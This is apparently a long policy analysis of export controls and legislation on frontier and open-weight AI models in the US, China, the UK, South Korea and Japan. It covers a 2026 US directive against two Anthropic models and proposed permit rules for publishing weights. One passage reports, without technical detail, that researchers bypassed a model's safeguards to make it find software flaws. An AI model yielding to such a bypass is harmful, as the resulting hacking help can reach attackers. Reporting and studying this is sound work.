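The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 was the only rule to put model weights on the control list. Its entry, 4E091, covered the weights of closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, but not published weights. It also exempted closed models trained with less compute than the most compute-intensive open model, so each larger open release would have raised the threshold for control. *The Open-Weight Paradox*, a forum post, criticises the rule for leaving most open development uncontrolled. The exemption had a sensible basis, however, since guarding a closed model's weights does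 little good if a comparable model is free to download.

The rule never took practical effect on weights. In May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it wouldn't enforce the rule, and on 19 November 2026 the Bureau formally removed most of it, including 4E091. The law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes the replacement, which controls chips instead. Suppliers now need a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if they know it will provide more than a set amount of computing power to companies headquartered in China or certain other countries.

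That amount equals roughly 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips. At 40% of their top speed for 16-bit arithmetic, those chips would take about a year to perform 10²⁵ operations, slightly more than V4-Pro's pre-training used. The rule therefore slows large training runs on rented chips without ruling them out, and a Chinese developer can still use chips inside China. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) argues that export controls still work in the right places, even though developers lose control of weights once they publish them. The rule fits that argument because it restricts computing power, which a government can withhold before a model exists.

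### The June 2026 directive

On 12 June 2026 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic an "is informed" letter about two closed models released three days earlier, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. They are the same underlying model, but Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public with strong safeguards and Mythos 5 to a few trusted organisations with fewer safeguards. The letter required a licence before any foreign national could access them, including foreign nationals in the United States and on Anthropic's own staff. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone.

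The directive was prompted by a report from Amazon researchers, who had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got it to find software flaws. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) called the problem narrow and the directive a misunderstanding. A senior official blamed the company's "recklessness" in responding to the problem, according to Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*.

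The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) calls the letter the first known American use of export controls against a particular frontier model. Its legal basis was doubtful. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) notes that the Bureau had said in three opinions between 2009 and 2014 that using software remotely is not an export. The letter also restricted foreigners from every country under a rule about military intelligence in particular countries, such as China and Russia.

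Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* adds that a user of a hosted model sees its answers but not its weights or code, so it is hard to say that the company has "released" the technology. The regulations don't treat giving a foreign national in the United States a finished program as a deemed export, even though an expert can sometimes reconstruct its source code. That would weaken a reply the department might make, that users can distil a model from the answers.

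A customer sued on 23 June. Three days later Lutnick let a group of American organisations use Mythos 5 again, and on 30 June, 18 days after imposing the controls, he withdrew them entirely (Spencer Fane, *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty*, 2026). Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Bureau, later told a House committee that other agencies hadn't reviewed the letter and weren't legally required to (S&P Global, 2026).

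According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company got the controls lifted after it trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time. It also promised the government earlier access to its most capable models. Anthropic could add the classifier because every request went through its own servers.

### GLM-5.2 and the limits of the comparison

Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on 13 June, the day after the directive, and the Commerce Department had no comparable way to switch it off. The department had put Z.ai on its Entity List in January 2025, but that list restricts what others may send to the company and does not stop it from giving its models away.

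Some commentators took the timing as proof that the restriction had failed. An article in *Alert* (Sivesind, 2026) has the headline claim that GLM-5.2 "just matched Mythos" at finding bugs, but the independent figures in the article don't compare the two. The security company Semgrep tested models on one kind of flaw, in which a website lets users open records that belong to someone else. GLM-5.2 scored about 39% on a measure that combines how many flaws a model finds with how many of its reports are right, and Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, scored 32–37%. In AISI's broader tests, GLM-5.2 was some months behind the best closed models.

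The timing doesn't show that the directive prompted the release. Z.ai must have spent months training the model, and one day was too short to change its plans much. Eighteen days is also too short to tell whether restricting closed models slows attackers.

Anthropic's tests are better evidence on the directive's value. The company gave the tasks from Amazon's report to older models, including the open-weight Kimi K2.7, and found that Kimi could identify the same flaws and write the same demonstration of an attack. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result, but if it is right, the ability that triggered the directive was already free to download, and shutting off Fable 5 removed almost no marginal risk of that kind. The same reasoning does not cover Mythos 5, because no open-weight model had its full abilities in June. *Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold* (2026) argues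 that the restriction was hard to sustain because comparable abilities were available elsewhere, which is plausible for Fable 5 but much less so for Mythos 5.

The same power could have more effect on an American developer that plans to publish weights. Weights are much more clearly "technology" than a chatbot's answers, and the exclusion for published material doesn't protect files that are still private. The Bureau could therefore send a letter shortly before a planned release and require a licence for it. The developer could challenge the letter, partly on free-speech grounds, but would have to hold the weights back in the meantime or risk a penalty. After publication, a letter could restrict the developer's later dealings but wouldn't affect copies that others already had.

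## Should the most capable models need permission before their weights are published?

The Commerce Department had to stretch its export rules to restrict Anthropic's models in June 2026. Several proposals in Congress would give the government power specifically to stop dangerous models, and one would forbid developers to release weights unless they took part in government tests. There is a good case for requiring permission for a small class of models that nobody has published yet, but the case is weak for models that are no more dangerous than those people can already download.

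### Where the proposals stand

None of the proposals is law. The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and any bill it hasn't passed by then lapses.

The most detailed proposal is the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925. Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced it on 23 July with Democrat Lori Trahan and four other members. It was referred to two House committees that day, the last action listed in LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026). Three other House members are drafting the SAFE AI Act. They published an outline on 19 November and are still taking advice on the text, according to the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026).

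In the Senate, John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar have been negotiating a separate bill. Gold (2026) called it the most likely route to a law this year but expected it to face difficulties (*Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks*). The negotiators had not published a text by mid-September, when Stan (2026) described the terms in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal's 2025 bill would require testing by the Energy Department (Biometric Update, *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*).

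Anthropic has also circulated a draft bill, which Politico published on 16 October. *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) summarises its terms. No member of Congress has introduced it, and the company promised to revise it after safety advocates objected (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*). Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September. It would impose a permanent ban and create a Cabinet-level department to police the industry (Barrett, 2026, *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*).

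| Proposal | Who is covered | Before release | Who can block a model, and on what proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations | Publish a report on the model, at the latest on release | The Commerce Secretary, on finding an imminent catastrophic risk |
| SAFE AI Act (outline) | Developers of frontier models | Have a safety framework and outside checks | The government, if a model poses a serious and immediate danger |
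| Thune–Cruz–Klobuchar talks | Developers of the most advanced models | Design models to prevent catastrophic risks | The government, if it judges a model unsafe; the developer can go to court |
| Hawley–Blumenthal bill | Developers above a very high compute threshold | Comply with an Energy Department testing programme | Release is illegal unless the developer complies |
| Anthropic's draft | Frontier developers | Undergo periodic evaluation by registered outsiders | A federal court, if Commerce proves an imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries |
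| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Anyone building superintelligence | Not applicable, since building it is illegal | The ban applies without a case-by-case decision |

### How the FRONTIER Act would treat published weights

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) defines deploying a model to include making it available for others to modify or copy, so the act covers open weights. It also lists the release of weights as an example of a "substantial modification", a change in deployment that requires a new assessment of catastrophic risk. A developer that first sold access to a model and later published the weights, as Moonshot did with Kimi K3.1 Pro, would so have to publish a second report. But it could publish the report and the weights at the same time, and no official would have to approve either.

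Larger developers have more duties. Those with revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion of AI spending over three years must register, follow a published safety framework and pay for a yearly audit. Above $5 billion of revenue and $10 billion of AI spending, a developer must also hire a licensed evaluator. The evaluator reports at least every six months on whether the developer controls its models' catastrophic risks well enough for the benefits to outweigh them. An evaluator that finds an imminent catastrophic risk has 72 hours to tell the Commerce Secretary, who can then act in three steps:

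1. The Secretary issues a provisional order on a preliminary judgement that the risk exists. The developer gets notice and a chance to fix the problem first, unless the danger is too urgent.
2. The developer has 10 days to request a hearing. The Secretary must decide within 30 days of the request and has to show adequate evidence for the order, which lapses after 45 days at most.
3. The Secretary makes a written finding and issues a final order, which lasts 90 days and needs a new finding for each renewal. The developer can challenge it in federal court.

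Breaking an order can cost $10 million per violation per day, and a person who does so wilfully can go to prison for up to ten years.

The most useful clause for regulating open weights lets an order restrict particular "channels of access". The Secretary could use it to forbid a developer to publish a model's weights but let it keep selling access through its own service, with filters and monitoring.

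The order would also apply to modified versions of the model, and to new models that developers train largely on its outputs. But it binds only the original developer, its affiliates and successors, and people who knowingly act together with them. Anyone else who had already downloaded and fine-tuned the weights could keep using and sharing the result. The power is therefore almost useless unless Commerce acts before the weights are published, yet no clause requires a developer to announce a planned release in advance. Commerce might first learn of a release from the report the developer files that day.

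The threshold of 10²⁶ operations is a bigger problem. Ergo would need about 300 trillion training tokens to reach it, roughly seven times as many as DeepSeek used for V4.1-Flash, so the act almost certainly wouldn't cover Ergo. The official in charge could raise the threshold by regulation but not lower it, even as training becomes more efficient.

The bill's definition of catastrophic risk includes a version of marginal risk. Its thresholds for deaths, injuries and damage match those in California's SB 53, but help with a weapon counts only if it is not publicly available. Information does not count if people can find much the same thing from sources other than AI models. Not counting other AI models as sources is sensible because it stops a developer from excusing dangerous information by pointing to a rival's recent release. The bill is less clear about practical help, which a developer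 might call publicly available once any open model can give it.

No clause specifies who pays when a modified copy harms someone. States could still apply general laws that don't single out AI developers, so a victim would probably have to sue for negligence and show that the developer should have foreseen the modification. Dean Ball, a former White House AI adviser, has drafted a model statute that treats anyone who substantially modifies weights as the developer of the modified model. That is fair to the original developer, but the victim would get little if the modifier is anonymous or has no money. California's vetoed SB 1047 would have kept the original developer responsible for most modified copies, making compensation more likely but open releases riskier for developers.

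The act would override state rules on transparency, audits and incident reports for catastrophic AI risks. The sponsors' *Section-by-Section Summary* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026) names California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as targets. The act would also be the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk. The government could then not enforce a repeat of the June directive if it justified the directive on that ground.

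### What the other proposals would change

Anthropic's draft would make a dangerous model much harder to block. Hashim (2026) explains in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court, which would not have to defer to the department or the outside evaluators. The court would also have to consider how a blocking order would harm the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode objects that the draft does not tell the court to consider the harm of leaving the model available.

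A slow court case does less damage when the model is closed, because a court can still order it shut down after release. To stop the release of weights, Commerce would have to learn of the danger, prepare a detailed case and win it before the release date. The draft also sets no standards for evaluators, who certify themselves. Charlie Bullock of the legal research group LawAI expects evaluators to compete by offering the cheapest and least demanding audits. Hashim does think the draft handles company security and models that escape containment better than the FRONTIER Act does.

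The Hawley–Blumenthal bill comes closest of the six to requiring a permit. It explicitly counts open-source release as deployment, which would be illegal unless the developer complied with the testing programme and handed over code, training data and weights on request. But a developer could comply with the programme without passing a test, so it might still be free to publish a model whose test results were alarming.

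The SAFE AI Act, which Jacobs calls "a floor – not a ceiling", would let states pass stricter rules than Congress. California, for example, could revive the ban on unreasonably risky releases that its governor vetoed in 2024. The FRONTIER Act and Anthropic's draft would both override much state law. The SAFE AI Act's sponsors didn't mention open weights in their announcement, so it's unclear how the final text will treat them.

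The superintelligence ban would apply earlier than any of these, because it would prohibit building the models, leaving no weights to publish. Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI...* (November 2026) reports that the bill would also outlaw systems with listed "precursor" traits and pause advanced AI development. The effect on open-weight models would depend largely on how many existing models have those traits.

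### The case for permission

A permit rule for open weights rests on four premises:

1. Nobody can undo the publication of weights.
2. Some models are dangerous enough to justify stopping publication.
3. Tests can identify those models in advance.
4. A national rule would keep dangerous abilities from many of the people who would misuse them.

Few people dispute that copies of a published model survive after its developer deletes the original. A better objection to requiring permission is that the largest models need expensive machines, so most users depend on hosting companies, which a government can regulate. But an attacker can rent a machine. Newer models also replace the largest ones within months, but the older models remain just as good at finding security flaws. They become less dangerous only as defenders fix the flaws they can find.

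Irreversibility also makes wrongly allowing a dangerous release a worse mistake than wrongly delaying a harmless one, because an agency can correct only the delay. Hospitals and companies lose some months of use, but the agency can then let the developer publish. This is the best argument for checking models before publication instead of punishing harm afterwards.

Whether models are dangerous enough to require permission depends on which models Congress has in mind. The UK's NCSC found that ordinary good practice would have stopped nearly all the AI-assisted attacks it had seen by November, and the evidence on biological weapons is thin. This evidence doesn't justify blocking a model like Ergo. The next generation is more worrying because, if the capability lag holds, somebody could publish weights with GPT-6.2 Astra's hacking ability by the middle of 2027. Defenders would use those weights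 too, but a developer could give them access some months before everyone else.

AISI's results suggest that tests can already separate models by hacking ability, because GPT-5.6 Sol never got through the network that GPT-6.2 Astra broke into every time. But tests are much better at showing that a model has a dangerous ability than that it lacks one. Testers may fail to elicit an ability the model has, and other people may add one later through further training. So an agency that had to certify each model as safe would either refuse almost everything or officially approve models on poor evidence. It would be better to let the agency refuse a permit when tests find a specific danger.

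Foreign releases are the most serious problem for the argument for requiring permission. If the US government had blocked Ergo on 1 December, anyone who wanted a capable open-weight model could still have downloaded Kimi K3.1 Pro, which Raschka places 84 days closer than Ergo to the best closed models. The order would have protected almost nobody and pushed American companies towards a Chinese supplier. Meyers (2026), in *Where the Weight Lies*, also asks whether a government could implement a ban on open weights at all. The FRONTIER Act defines developers broadly enough that it might cover a company in Beijing, but an order from Washington would have little force there.

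A national rule could still help when an American developer is about to publish a model well ahead of every open one. If OpenAI decided to release the weights of GPT-6.2 Astra, blocking the release would keep that level of hacking ability off private machines until another developer caught up. AISI's estimate of the lag suggests this would take 4 to 7 months, and defenders could use that time to patch vulnerabilities. The benefit would be worthwhile but temporary, and would apply to very few releases.

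Even if all four premises hold, requiring permits could protect the biggest companies from competition. Closed developers can meet a safety standard partly with system-level safeguards, which open developers can't rely on, so a regulator applying the same standard to both would tend to approve closed products and refuse equally capable open ones. Large companies can also afford more lawyers and auditors. OpenAI was already one of the few companies able to build powerful models when its chief executive, Sam Altman, called for licensing them in his Senate testimony in May 2023.

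Supporters of the FRONTIER Act reply that its thresholds spare small companies. In Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026), Representative Scott Franklin, a co-sponsor, describes it as a bill for a "handful of companies." Exempting small companies addresses the complaint about paperwork but not the one about competition, because many start-ups build on weights that much larger companies publish. Congress could reduce the harm by paying for the tests and letting developers publish if the agency hasn't objected by a short deadline.

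These arguments support a narrow rule. A developer would give notice before publishing the weights of a capable model, and the government could stop the release if tests found a dangerous ability well beyond those of models already public. The agency should also compare the model with models from a fixed earlier date, so that small increases do not accumulate. The FRONTIER Act contains most of the provisions this rule needs, but it does not require advance notice and its compute threshold is too high.

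### Who wants a ban?

Most of the organised pressure on Congress is for or against binding safety rules in general, not for a ban on open weights. In September, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation and more than a dozen other organisations, including Consumer Reports, Public Citizen and the Future of Life Institute, wrote to Senate leaders (ARI, 2026). They asked for enforceable government standards, for mandatory independent audits and for states to keep the right to go further, but didn't mention open weights.

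The letter that Nvidia, Microsoft and others signed does concern open weights, and it asks for targeted measures. A rule confined to the few most dangerous releases could in principle satisfy both groups, but they would probably disagree about who runs the tests and who decides what counts as dangerous. Stan reports that the Senate negotiators were also divided over who should run the tests.

### Are weights speech?

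The First Amendment makes a permit rule legally risky. American courts are especially suspicious of prior restraint (a government order that stops someone from publishing), and a developer could argue that a file of weights is a publication like any other. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers it unclear whether weights are speech, but argues that any licensing system should include First Amendment protections.

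The nearest precedents concern computer code. In the 1990s the government told the mathematician Daniel Bernstein that he needed an export licence to publish the source code of an encryption program. A federal appeals panel ruled for him in 1999. It held that programmers use source code to express ideas, and that the licensing rules gave officials too much discretion with too little court oversight. The full court withdrew the opinion to rehear the case, and the government then relaxed its rules, so the decision is influential but not binding. The panel had also left open whether the same protection covers object code, the version a machine runs.

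Another appeals court agreed in *Junger v. Daley* (2000) that source code is protected speech, but said the government may have more room to regulate what the code does. *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001) is less favourable to publishers. A website had posted a program that unlocked encrypted DVDs. The court accepted that code can be speech but upheld an order to take the program down because the law targeted the program's function rather than any message.

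Weights resemble object code more than source code, since a training program sets the numbers and nobody reads them for an argument. But researchers share weights to communicate results, and the weights reflect the developer's choices about how the model should answer. Courts would probably follow *Corley* and accept some restriction on what the weights can do, though this is far from certain. The government would then need an important purpose and a rule that doesn't restrict much more speech than necessary. It would have trouble defending an order blocking the release of an American model when a comparable Chinese one was free to download, because the order would achieve so little.

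In 1979, for example, a judge barred *The Progressive*, a political magazine, from publishing an article on how hydrogen bombs work. The government dropped the case after a newspaper printed similar information.

If weights do count as speech, *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a Supreme Court case about film censorship, sets the main requirements. The censor must go to court and prove its case, any restraint before the ruling must be brief, and the court must decide promptly. The Supreme Court is more lenient with permit rules that don't depend on what a person wants to say. Those need clear standards and effective access to a court. A careful licensing law for weights would therefore:

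- base refusals on measured abilities, never on the opinions a model expresses;
- give officials a short deadline and treat silence as permission;
- make the government justify a refusal to a judge within days;
- end each restriction automatically unless the government proves its case again.

The FRONTIER Act meets the last condition and part of the first. But a developer could lose 45 days before a judge considered the evidence against its model, because courts can't review a provisional order until a final one follows, unless the developer claims that the act itself is unconstitutional. The developer, not the government, then has to sue. Anthropic's draft fits *Freedman* much better because Commerce must first prove its case to a court. Congress could combine the two by letting the Secretary stop a release for a week or two while a judge hears the case.

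### Alternatives to a permit

A safe harbour gives legal protection to developers who meet a standard and leaves others free to publish. Usually, a developer that passes approved tests and documents its model is protected from some lawsuits over what strangers later do with it. This suits open weights because unpredictable liability discourages careful developers most. However, victims may lose the only defendant able to compensate them, and a weak standard would protect developers without requiring meaningful precautions in return. The FRONTIER Act offers this kind of protection to licensed evaluators, whom victims could sue only for wilful misconduct, but does not extend it to developers.

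The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* (2026) proposes attaching a condition to the antitrust exemption that leading companies want so they can cooperate against security threats and the copying of their models. Companies that used the exemption would have to release capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule, once each model passed an independent risk evaluation. The think tank argues that developers choose Chinese models partly because American releases are too irregular to plan around.

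The proposal would probably increase the supply of tested American models. It also avoids most of the First Amendment problem because it doesn't forbid anyone to publish. It works best for older models whose abilities are already public. For newer ones, a fixed schedule would pressure evaluators to approve a release the company had promised. The proposal also wouldn't affect developers who don't want the exemption, including all Chinese developers.

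Staged release slows publication so that each step provides evidence for the next. In 2019, OpenAI published four sizes of GPT-2 over nine months, ending with the largest. A developer today could start with a hosted service, then give selected researchers and defenders access, and finally publish the weights. A law could set a minimum length for the hosted stage, perhaps three to six months for a model with strong hacking skills. But the hosted stage only shows how people misuse a model that still has its safeguards. The developer would also have to let trusted testers remove those safeguards to learn much about what happens after publication.

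Public money could make safer open models more attractive, either through payments to American developers, as Hedlin proposes, or through grants of computing power tied to safety standards. Most companies want a cheap and capable model, and many would choose a tested one if it performed as well. Subsidies would not sway attackers, some of whom chose DeepSeek's models partly for their lack of visible guardrails, according to the FBI. Subsidies can therefore reduce accidents and dependence on Chinese developers, but they can't replace a power to stop an exceptionally dangerous release.

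## How do China and other countries treat open models?

China regulates AI services offered to its own public much more heavily than it regulates published weights. But since 16 October 2026, Chinese developers have had to register some releases with the government in advance, and proposed export rules would require a licence for the largest and most capable models. The United Kingdom, South Korea and Japan have no general rules that single out open weights, and no international agreement restricts their release.

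### What China requires of services and of published weights

China's main rules on generative AI, the Interim Measures of August 2023, cover services that generate text, images, audio or video for the public in mainland China. They exclude companies and research bodies that develop the technology without offering it to the public there. Publishing a model's weights appears to fall outside the measures, because it doesn't generate content for anyone. The duties fall on whoever offers the model to the public as a service, even if another company trained it.

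| Duty | Running a public service in China | Publishing weights |
|---|---|---|
| Register with the internet regulator | Required if the service could influence public opinion | None |
| Complete a security assessment | Required if the service could influence public opinion | None |
| Label AI-generated content, visibly and in the file's metadata | Required since September 2025 | None for the developer; applies to services that use the model |
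| Register a technology export with the Commerce Ministry | None | Required since October 2026 for technologies on a draft list |

The security assessment deals mostly with political content, discrimination and other people's rights, so it reveals little about whether a model can help with hacking. It still affects open models indirectly, because most leading Chinese developers also run a public service. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, notes that their models have some political discipline built into the weights at release. Under a 2024 technical guideline, companies that build a service on someone else's model were also supposed to choose a registered one, so a developer that wants Chinese businesses to use its weights has a reason to register the model anyway.

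China's national AI Safety Governance Framework addresses open models more directly. The second version, from September 2025, warns that flaws in an open model can spread to models built on it, and that criminals can more easily train malicious versions. But the framework is guidance, and developers don't have to run any particular test before publishing a model.

### The October 2026 export proposal

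On 16 October China's commerce and science ministries proposed adding 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI, to the country's catalogue of banned and restricted exports (MOFCOM's *商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号* (2026)). An earlier revision, in July 2025, added several battery-making technologies, according to CSET's *Chinese Catalogue of Technologies Prohibited or Restricted from Export* (2025).

Token Runner's *Beijing's Turn* (2026) goes through the draft list item by item. The list would restrict a large model that meets any one of these tests:

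- its training took at least 10²⁶ operations;
- it has at least two trillion parameters;
- it ranks in the world's top ten on mainstream public evaluations at the time of export.

The last two tests could cover models that fall below a compute threshold. Kimi K3, with 2.8 trillion parameters, exceeds the size limit but is probably below the compute limit. DeepSeek V4-Pro is below both, so it would be restricted only if it ranked in the top ten. Unlike a fixed threshold, a ranking adjusts as models improve. But as with the EU's "most advanced" standard, a model drops out once others overtake it, and a developer can't easily know the rank of a model that nobody outside the company has tested.

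China's proposed export restrictions would not stop most open releases. The proposal excludes models that are already public, and new open releases would get automatic licences, as Caixin's *中国限制或禁止出口AI、生物医药和光伏三领域共40项技术* (2026) reports. The Commerce Ministry's spokesperson said that in these cases companies could in effect export as soon as they file. Companies would not need a licence to sell access to a restricted model abroad through an app or a programming interface. By contrast, the US directive of June 2026 cut off foreigners who used Anthropic's models remotely.

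The outright bans matter more, because a developer can't get a licence for a banned technology. They would cover AI that generates and mutates malicious code, and models trained on China's "core data" (a legal category for data that bears on national security and other vital state interests) and offered as a service. AI-assisted discovery of software flaws would be restricted. If officials applied these entries to general-purpose models with strong hacking skills, they could delay or stop a release without a new law. The ministry says most entries have specific technical limits, which would make it harder to apply them so broadly.

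The registration duty applies now and will remain in force until the final catalogue takes effect. It covers licensing a listed technology for use abroad, and companies evidently think this includes open releases. MiniMax told the Hong Kong stock exchange on 23 October that it had registered the open-source release of some models. DeepSeek has also registered open-source releases, according to Yuyuan Tantian, a commentary account run by the state broadcaster CCTV.

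China therefore has a form of the advance notice the FRONTIER Act lacks, but it is poorly designed for judging misuse. Developers must state the recipient, the destination country and the expected price, which makes sense for a sale to one customer but not for a file anyone can download. The main information the ministry asks for doesn't include test results.

### Is a wider restriction coming?

In a speech at the World AI Conference in Shanghai on 17 July 2026, Xi Jinping called for encouraging open source, but also for laws, monitoring and emergency systems to keep AI secure, according to CNAS's *Can China Keep Its AI Open?* (2026). Webster thinks the government hasn't decided how to balance the two aims. He points out that the phrase Xi used for openness goes back to a 2017 plan, written before large language models existed, so it is weak evidence of a commitment to publishing weights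 in particular.

Chinese officials have at least considered going further. Reuters reported in July that they had talked to Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai about restricting foreign access to China's most advanced models, including unreleased ones (AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026)). According to CNAS, the options included barring public release.

*Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* (Cheung and Wang, 2026) describes a plan that Chen Bing, a legal scholar at Nankai University, presented at a Supreme People's Court roundtable in May. Developers would only have to file basic open-source technology with a regulator. Frontier technology would need a security assessment and face export controls, and developers generally could not openly release technology central to national security. The October draft resembles this plan, but its automatic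 licences are much more lenient than Chen's security assessments.

Another scholar, Huang Li, would prohibit publishing any model whose weights could help someone find system vulnerabilities or make parts of a biological or chemical weapon. Taken literally, the condition on vulnerabilities would already rule out most capable coding models.

China also has strong reasons to keep publishing model weights. In *Beyond DeepSeek*, Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues trace the rise of Chinese open-weight models to the period after late 2022, when the United States restricted chip exports and OpenAI launched ChatGPT. Chips remain scarce. Cheung and Wang report that DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told investors in May that China had only 5% of America's computing power. Publishing weights lets developers elsewhere improve Chinese models and lets Chinese chipmakers adapt their products to them. It also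 helps companies win foreign customers who don't trust a Chinese service. A Z.ai product director said the company couldn't enter the American market otherwise.

Two other arguments for openness are less convincing. Developers could privately supply weights to the Chinese banks, ministries and armed forces that need to run models offline on secret data, so this need doesn't justify publishing the weights. Attackers can also rent machines or use smaller models, as many Artex users did. This weakens the argument, made by a Z.ai engineer to Cheung and Wang, that publication changes little because few people have enough computing power to threaten China with the largest models.

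A general ban looks unlikely soon. The government could have stopped Kimi K3 in July and didn't, and Moonshot published Kimi K3.1 Pro 19 days after the October announcement. Officials seem more likely to hold back individual models with unusual hacking ability. Webster doubts that fear of dissidents would lead to a clampdown, since the state already monitors the platforms they would need, but he thinks cyberattacks on Chinese interests could. A serious attack on a Chinese target using a Chinese open-weight model would probably change policy faster than any scholarly proposal.

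Companies may also close their models for commercial reasons. ByteDance keeps its Doubao models closed, and Alibaba sold access to Qwen 3 Max without publishing the weights. The October draft slightly increases the incentive to keep models closed, because a hosted service avoids the export paperwork.

### The United Kingdom, South Korea and Japan

The United Kingdom has no general AI statute, and publishing a model's weights doesn't change its developer's duties. AISI tests advanced models but has no legal power to demand access to one or delay its release. It needs the developer's cooperation to test a closed model, but it can download an open-weight one. The government's 2025 Crime and Policing Bill makes a narrow exception to this light approach. It includes an offence that targets AI tools made or adapted to produce sexual images of children. The offence depends on what the tool is for,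 so it doesn't cover a general-purpose model merely because someone could misuse it.

South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since 22 January 2026, also has no special exemption for open models and imposes no extra duties on developers who publish them. Developers must assess and reduce risks throughout a model's life if its training took at least 10²⁶ operations and it meets further conditions. As in California, that threshold probably excludes the leading open models. Companies that offer generative AI products must tell users that the product uses generative AI and label its output, so a business that builds a chatbot on downloaded weights has those duties itself. The government promised at least a year without fines while companies adjust.

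Japan's 2025 AI promotion law creates no binding duty for anyone who publishes weights. Businesses are expected to cooperate with government policy, and the government can investigate harmful uses and give advice, but the law sets no fines. A developer could ignore that advice without breaking the law, though a company that sells to Japanese ministries would have good reason to follow it.

### What other countries would lose

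Many governments without a leading AI company use open weights to build models for their own languages and public services. Consensus Drift's *Open Weights and Sovereign AI* analyses an index of government-backed language-model projects compiled by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. As of January 2026, the index had 50 such projects outside the United States and China. Forty disclosed how they were built, and 23 of those used an existing open model for at least part of the work.

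These projects relied more on American weights than Chinese ones. Of the 36 uses of a base model they disclosed, 14 were of Meta's Llama, 7 of Mistral's models, 6 of Google's Gemma and 5 of Alibaba's Qwen. Only one project used Qwen before 2025, but four more adopted it that year, one in each quarter. Two of the four were in Thailand, one was in Uganda and one was in the United Arab Emirates. The figures predate the large releases of 2026 and leave out private companies, which may depend much more on Chinese models.

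In October, Vivek Chilukuri of CNAS responded to the Chinese proposal with *A Closing Door on Open Weights?*. According to CNAS's summary, he sees the draft as a possible shift away from China's long support for open-weight models, with implications for other countries' AI sovereignty. *No, China isn't killing its open AI (yet)* (2026), an opinion column in The Straits Times, argues that a cut-off could harm foreign start-ups and research institutions even more than China's own AI industry.

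Nobody would lose the models they already have. A hospital in Nairobi could keep running its copy of GLM-5.2 for as long as its hardware worked. But it would not get newer versions, including any fixes for flaws in its current one, and its model would gradually fall behind the closed models that richer institutions can pay for.

The loss would also depend on who else publishes open models. For some users, such as software engineers, Ergo is now nearly as good as the best Chinese model. But American companies may not keep publishing open models either. Consensus Drift reports that Meta's AI chief, Alexandr Wang, said the original Muse Spark was unsuitable for open release as it stood. Meta later published Muse Spark Open, but under a restrictive licence.

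The June directive against Anthropic showed foreign customers that Washington could cut off a closed American service too. An article in Lawfare argues that the damage to trust outlasted the restrictions. It notes that even Palantir, an American defence contractor, has advised customers to use open weights to retain control.

Open weights don't remove dependence entirely. CFG's *Towards European Open Digital Ecosystems* warns that if Europe adopted Chinese models uncritically, it would only replace one dependency with another. Sharma (2026), in *Open-Weight Diplomacy*, compares China's approach to Huawei's in telecoms, where profit and influence come from products sold around the cheap or free part. The comparison works best for countries that also buy Chinese cloud services. A country that runs the weights on its own machines can replace the model much more easily than it could replace a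 telephone network.

IAPP's *A view from DC* describes how China presents its open models as a global public good. Access to them could also become a source of influence. In July, 29 countries became founding members of the World AI Cooperation Organization, based in Shanghai, and China's Commerce Ministry spokesperson promised easier technology exports for cooperation between members. This promise adds little while anyone can download the weights, but it would become valuable if China restricted them for non-members.

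Governments that want to avoid both suppliers can train a model from scratch, as Switzerland and Spain have done. They can then choose the training data and languages, but matching the leading models would cost far more than adapting one of them. A cheaper precaution is to keep verified copies of several models from different countries, along with the software and staff needed to run them.

### Do any international commitments cover open releases?

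No international agreement in force requires governments to restrict open weights or developers to test them before release. The closest is a voluntary promise that companies made at the Seoul AI summit in May 2024, and a company that breaks it faces only criticism. The companies agreed not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its severe risks below limits they would set themselves. Publishing weights is a way of deploying a model, so the promise should cover it. Amazon, Mistral and Z.ai signed, but Moonshot didn't.

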